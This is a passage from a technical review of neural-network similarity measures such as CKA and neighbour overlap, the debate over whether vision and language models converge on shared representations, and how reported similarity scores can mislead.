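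The reply is weaker for inputs that lie far from the rest, because massive activations arise in ordinary training. If one of two otherwise identical models had such an activation at one token in 10,000, CKA could fall almost to zero, as in the table above.

Different networks can also get high similarity scores without any manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on correct labels with one that had memorised random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA, even though their filters looked very different and weren't equally useful for classifying images.

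The reply is weakest when only the company that trained a model knows how it was trained. Davari and colleagues advise caution in comparing open pre-trained models, because the models' training may be unknown or uncontrolled.

### Scores reported by an interested party

A company accused of copying a competitor's model might report a low CKA between the two models. Another company might report a high CKA to show that a cheaper version of its model works like the original. Either company could have reached its score by altering a model or by choosing how to measure similarity.

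A researcher can also raise the score without dishonesty, by making choices that may simply be convenient, such as using few inputs or inputs from many categories, keeping the first token of each text, or reporting only the best pair of layers. The effects can be as large as those of deliberate manipulation.

The choice of inputs, tokens and layers doesn't alter the models, so anyone with both sets of weights can repeat the comparison with different choices. If the weights are secret, the company can let an outsider choose the inputs and the method before anyone computes a score. A score reported without these choices is hard to interpret, even if the company acted in good faith.

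Repeating the comparison on other data works less well when the model itself has been altered, since Davari and colleagues' altered networks kept their new CKA maps even on medical images. A different measure may reveal the change. Moving one input far enough to lower CKA to 0.10 leaves neighbour overlap at 0.9999. A gap like this is a reason to look for outlying inputs, although measures can also disagree when nobody has altered the model. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, but someone who knows which ones a reviewer will use can optimise for all of them.

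A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that a company did not copy a model, because further training might lower the score without hurting performance much. A high CKA is also weak evidence that a cheaper version works like the original, since even the model with "yes" and "no" exchanged would score 1. A company that makes this claim about a cheaper version should also let outsiders compare the two models' outputs on inputs the company did not choose.

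## Do models become more alike as they become more capable?

The answer depends on the measure. Across pairs of one vision model and one language model, neighbour overlap rises with the language model's capability, with or without a correction for chance. CKA and Procrustes also rise, but much less after the correction. Researchers disagree about what this difference means, and results for pairs of language models are also mixed.

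### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same underlying structure.

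One argument for convergence is that a representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, which leaves fewer candidates. Another is that larger networks can get closer to the best solution, if there is one. A third is that training favours simple solutions, so large networks shouldn't become less alike merely because they have the capacity to.

They support this with a proof for an idealised world of discrete events, each of which has exactly one image and one caption. In this world, a contrastive learner ends up with

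$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together. Because events, images and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. A vision model and a language model would therefore have the same inner products up to a constant, and exactly the same distances. The proof no longer applies when an image and its caption contain different information, as they usually do. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did give higher alignment between the two kinds of model.

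Their main evidence is the overlap between models' lists of ten nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 image-recognition tasks had more similar lists on 1,000 photographs of places. Scale doesn't fully explain this trend, because 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained on various image collections, many of them synthetic. The training images are probably why some of the weak models performed poorly and differed from one another.

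Huh and colleagues then compared language models from three families with vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Overlap with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. But it reached only 0.16, which is well above the chance level of 0.01 and far below the maximum of 1. At that score, fewer than two of an input's ten neighbours matched on average. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

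*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adopted neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper argues that it may not matter whether two models agree on how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Choosing a measure after seeing which one shows a trend weakens the evidence, although later studies have reproduced this trend. The paper also tested a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. The trend was clear for small neighbourhoods but became less conclusive as they widened towards all 1,024 inputs, where the measure becomes ordinary CKA. The evidence therefore came mainly from close neighbours, although the hypothesis concerns the whole representation.

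### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. The widest models had 8,192 features for only 1,024 inputs, and CKA can be high by chance when features outnumber inputs this much. The researchers calibrated each score by rescaling it so that the level models reach with shuffled inputs becomes zero. For each measure, they then correlated the scores with the language models' capability.

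| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The paper concludes that the apparent convergence in overall geometry came mostly from width and depth, although correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 aren't zero. It also found no alignment after calibration when CKA was computed with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which makes it depend on the distances between nearby inputs. The models' representations therefore increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

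From this, they propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but models with the same neighbours can still differ in overall geometry. Comparisons between video and language models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability, while neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability if the video model was large enough.

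### Why one study found a CKA trend and the other hardly did

The raw correlation of 0.86 seems to conflict with the very weak CKA trend reported by Huh and colleagues. This may be partly because a correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how much. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 for three successively better models have a perfect correlation with capability, but most people would call that trend weak.

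Preprocessing also has a large effect. In their main experiments, Huh and colleagues clipped activations above the 95th percentile, to limit outlying features, and scaled every vector to length 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared clipping and scaling with scaling alone on the BLOOMZ language models. It used the middle layer of each model and subtracted the average score for shuffled inputs.

| Measure | Trend with model size, clipping and scaling | Scaling only |
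|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.84 | −0.92 |

Here and below, a trend is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its score, averaged over the vision models. Leaving out the clipping turns a fairly steady rise into a steady fall. Huh and colleagues describe their CKA result as an initial effort, so they may have used different preprocessing for it than in the later experiments. The reversal for neighbour overlap is a bigger problem for both hypotheses because they rely on that measure. However, the reversal was seen in one family at one depth, and it doesn't show that clipping creates the trend in general.

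### When calibration itself removes the trend

*From Plato to Aristotle* also questions whether the calibrated CKA scores show that overall geometry has stopped converging. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best score over all pairs of layers. CKA's chance level grows with effective dimension, so it differs between layers, and the layer that scores best on real data may not be the one with the highest chance level.

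Suppose the best pair of layers has a raw CKA of 0.40 for a small language model and 0.45 for a larger one, with a chance level of 0.10 for both. Calibrated at that pair alone, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Now suppose another pair has a chance level of 0.20 for the small model and 0.35 for the larger one. This pair gives the best score on shuffled data, so the thresholds become 0.20 and 0.35. The calibrated best score then falls from 0.25 for the small model to 0.15 for the larger one.

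*From Plato to Aristotle* found this pattern in real models. It compared four families of language models with 17 vision models, again using the best score over all pairs of layers.

| Language models | Parameters | CKA trend with size, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
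| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold by only 0.0063, so the trend remained after calibration. Gröger and colleagues used the three families in which the trend disappeared, but not Pythia. Calibration changed the trends of neighbour overlap and debiased CKA by at most 0.06, because their chance levels don't differ between layers.

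When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the CKA trend had the same sign before and after calibration in all four families. *From Plato to Aristotle* therefore treats convergence in overall geometry as an open question. The samples are too small to settle it, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, and three models fall into any particular order by chance one time in six.

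Calibrating the best score is still a valid way to test whether two models are more alike than expected by chance. The example shows why the calibrated score may be a poor way to compare a small model with a large one.

### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* raises a different objection. Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers the whole set of inputs and depends on distances, so if only one of the two measures rises with capability, either difference could be the reason.

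To separate them, the study added a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build one, we go through all possible links from shortest to longest and keep each one that joins two groups not yet connected. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share.

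Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, spanning-tree overlap and neighbour overlap both generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation was 0.968. Spanning-tree overlap stayed significant after calibration in every pair. The study concludes that convergence isn't limited to local neighbourhoods.

It then made both measures stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

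$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the distances between the same pair of inputs in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model. A smaller $\tau$ requires closer agreement.

| $\tau$ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap retained | Spanning-tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
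| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as $\tau$ shrinks, so the drop alone isn't evidence against convergence. The rise with model size also flattened, at much the same rate for both measures, which is more informative. Fewer shared pairs have any weight under the strict settings, so noise could explain some of the flattening. The figures suggest that the two models' distances for a shared neighbour typically differ by roughly 10% to 20%, a moderate disagreement but large enough to fail a test that requires agreement to within 1%.

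On this account, models converge on which inputs they relate to each other, whether those inputs are near or far apart, but converge much less on the distances between them. This is consistent with the Aristotelian hypothesis about distances but, unlike that hypothesis, does not limit the convergence to local neighbourhoods.

That disagreement depends on whether spanning trees measure global structure, and *From Plato to Aristotle* gives a good reason to doubt that they do. Each tree is built by adding the shortest links first, so it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because the input isn't yet connected to anything when that link is considered. Across 136 pairs of models, these links made up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links that two trees shared. It is therefore unsurprising that tree overlap correlates strongly with neighbour overlap.

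The remaining links, which connect separate groups of neighbours, are better evidence about global structure. In at least 93% of pairs, the models agreed on these links more than chance would predict. But it is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. The only trend reported, for BLOOMZ in the last layer, was 0.57 and not statistically significant.

### Claims of different strength

*From Plato to Aristotle* proposes what it calls the lattice representation hypothesis to account for the dispute. It ranks kinds of agreement from strongest to weakest: identical distances, distances that match up to a common scale (a CKA of 1), the same order of distances, and identical neighbour lists or spanning trees. Agreement at one level guarantees agreement at every level below it, but not the reverse. At the lowest level, neighbour lists and spanning trees do not determine each other.

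The idealised learners of Huh and colleagues agree on all distances, which is the strongest form of agreement considered here. The measured evidence concerns neighbour lists, which are near the weakest. The Platonic hypothesis could therefore be too strong even though its evidence is sound. But stronger forms of agreement imply weaker ones only when the agreement is exact, so we can't infer from this whether a rise in neighbour overlap from 0.10 to 0.16 should come with a rise in CKA.

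The paired models in *From Plato to Aristotle* order many distances differently. This counts against one possible explanation for the gap, that models order distances alike but stretch them differently, which would lower CKA without affecting neighbours. For each of its 136 pairs, the paper fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then allowing any increasing curve. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch, so most of what the straight line left unexplained is scatter.

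### Larger sets of test inputs

The neighbour overlaps above between images and Wikipedia captions all come from about 1,000 inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) used much larger sets, including one with a million image-caption pairs. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that this study found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

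*From Plato to Aristotle* measured the effect of set size on captioned photographs. For 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the median overlap between ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. Keeping the number of neighbours at ten in a larger set tests finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours was instead a fixed fraction of the set, the overlap stayed almost the same.

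The overlap fell as the set grew, but the chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap went from about twice chance to 14 times chance. Fine-grained agreement is still limited. As the set grew, however, the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different starting points stayed nearly the same, which shows that models with the same design and training data can agree on fine distinctions.

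### Pairs of language models

Two studies from November 2026 examine whether language models grow more like each other, which these cross-modal results don't show. The studies reach different answers using CKA.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They estimated a direction vector for each of 1,456 words at each layer, instead of starting from activations. Moving the activations in a word's direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They scaled these vectors to the same length and used debiased CKA to compare their arrangement in 207 pairs of models from different families.

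| What the comparison uses | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|
| Word directions, first block | 0.50 |
| Word directions, late layers | 0.78 |
| Output weights for each word | 0.64 |
| Activations | 0.76 |
| Activations, with large values clipped | 0.88 |
| Word directions, words shuffled | 0.002 |

Within each family, the late-layer score for word directions rose by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the rise came below about one billion parameters, with little change above that. Neighbour overlap with ten neighbours agreed with CKA, probably because debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at any width and scaling the vectors prevents a few long ones from dominating.

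Model size has a small effect on similarity scores compared with preprocessing. Clipping large activations raised CKA by 0.12, more than twice what a tenfold increase in model size added to the score for word directions. If one study clips activations and another doesn't, readers could easily mistake the difference between their scores for convergence.

The other study, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, compared 14 instruction-tuned models in 91 pairs. For each of 75 behaviours, such as answering in French or adopting a persona, it trained a fixed set of vectors that produces the behaviour when added to a model's activations. It then compared how the two models in each pair arrange the 75 behaviours. It measured a pair's capability by how well the weaker model predicts encyclopaedia text.

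Similarity rose with capability under RSA (rank correlation 0.68) and neighbour overlap (0.40), but not under CKA. RSA used only the order of the angles between vectors, whereas CKA also depends on the vectors' lengths, so a few behaviours with long vectors may have dominated the CKA scores. The study did not test this explanation. The 91 pairs also provide weaker evidence than 91 independent pairs would, because each model appears in 13 of them.

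Both studies compare directions tied to particular words or behaviours, and activations on ordinary text may follow a different trend. Usama and Chang found that untrained models had a higher CKA with one another than trained ones did, so similarity between language models is not zero before training.

### Strong agreement is not growing agreement

Wu and Khosla did use activations on ordinary sentences. Their 16 language models agreed far more about all pairs of sentences (a correlation of about 0.53) than about the smallest neighbourhoods (0.10). This doesn't refute the Aristotelian hypothesis, in which local agreement is what lasts, even though it looks like the reverse. Wu and Khosla compared close and distant sentences within the same pairs of models and didn't test how agreement changes with capability, so agreement about close sentences could be low and still be growing.

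The value of 0.10 is also hard to interpret because the measure keeps a pair of sentences if they are close neighbours in either model. For two unrelated models, half of the pairs it keeps would be close in the first model and at random distances in the second, and the other half would be the reverse. With small neighbourhoods, this selection alone gives a correlation of about −0.6, whereas the chance level for all pairs is zero. A score of 0.10 is therefore much further above chance than it appears. Wu and Khosla also used a version that avoids this bias by giving each pair a gradual weight, the product of its closeness in the two models, and found the same pattern. That version better supports their conclusion that models agree less about close sentences.

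They also varied the sentences to find out what makes the models' representations similar. In one experiment, RSA was 0.47 when both models received the original sentences. It fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but it fell to 0.22 when one received the same words in scrambled order. In another experiment, they gave both models identical lists of invented words, and RSA was still 0.31. Invented words don't describe anything, so a shared model of reality can't easily account for this similarity. It may come from spelling, length or other features that any language model would encode.

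### Capability or training

More capable language models do not always align better with vision models. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report training a text model with 109 million parameters that aligned with two well-known image encoders better than every language model they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters.

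Their model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. They prove that separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation if the two views are always observations of the same scene. They also show that next-token prediction, the usual training method for language models, is a form of JEPA whose views are parts of a single document. Because these views are less suitable, language models need far more scale to reach the same alignment. On the same texts, training with better views needed 42 times fewer samples.

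More training data doesn't guarantee convergence either. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows this with linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. The reconstruction step can undo any invertible change to the compressed representation, so the data alone don't determine its geometry. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs met the study's standards for agreement on CKA or neighbour lists, however many samples they used. When weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, was added, the runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 samples.

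This theory fitted nonlinear networks less well. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures without weight decay, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbour lists, although the researchers had predicted they wouldn't agree reliably.
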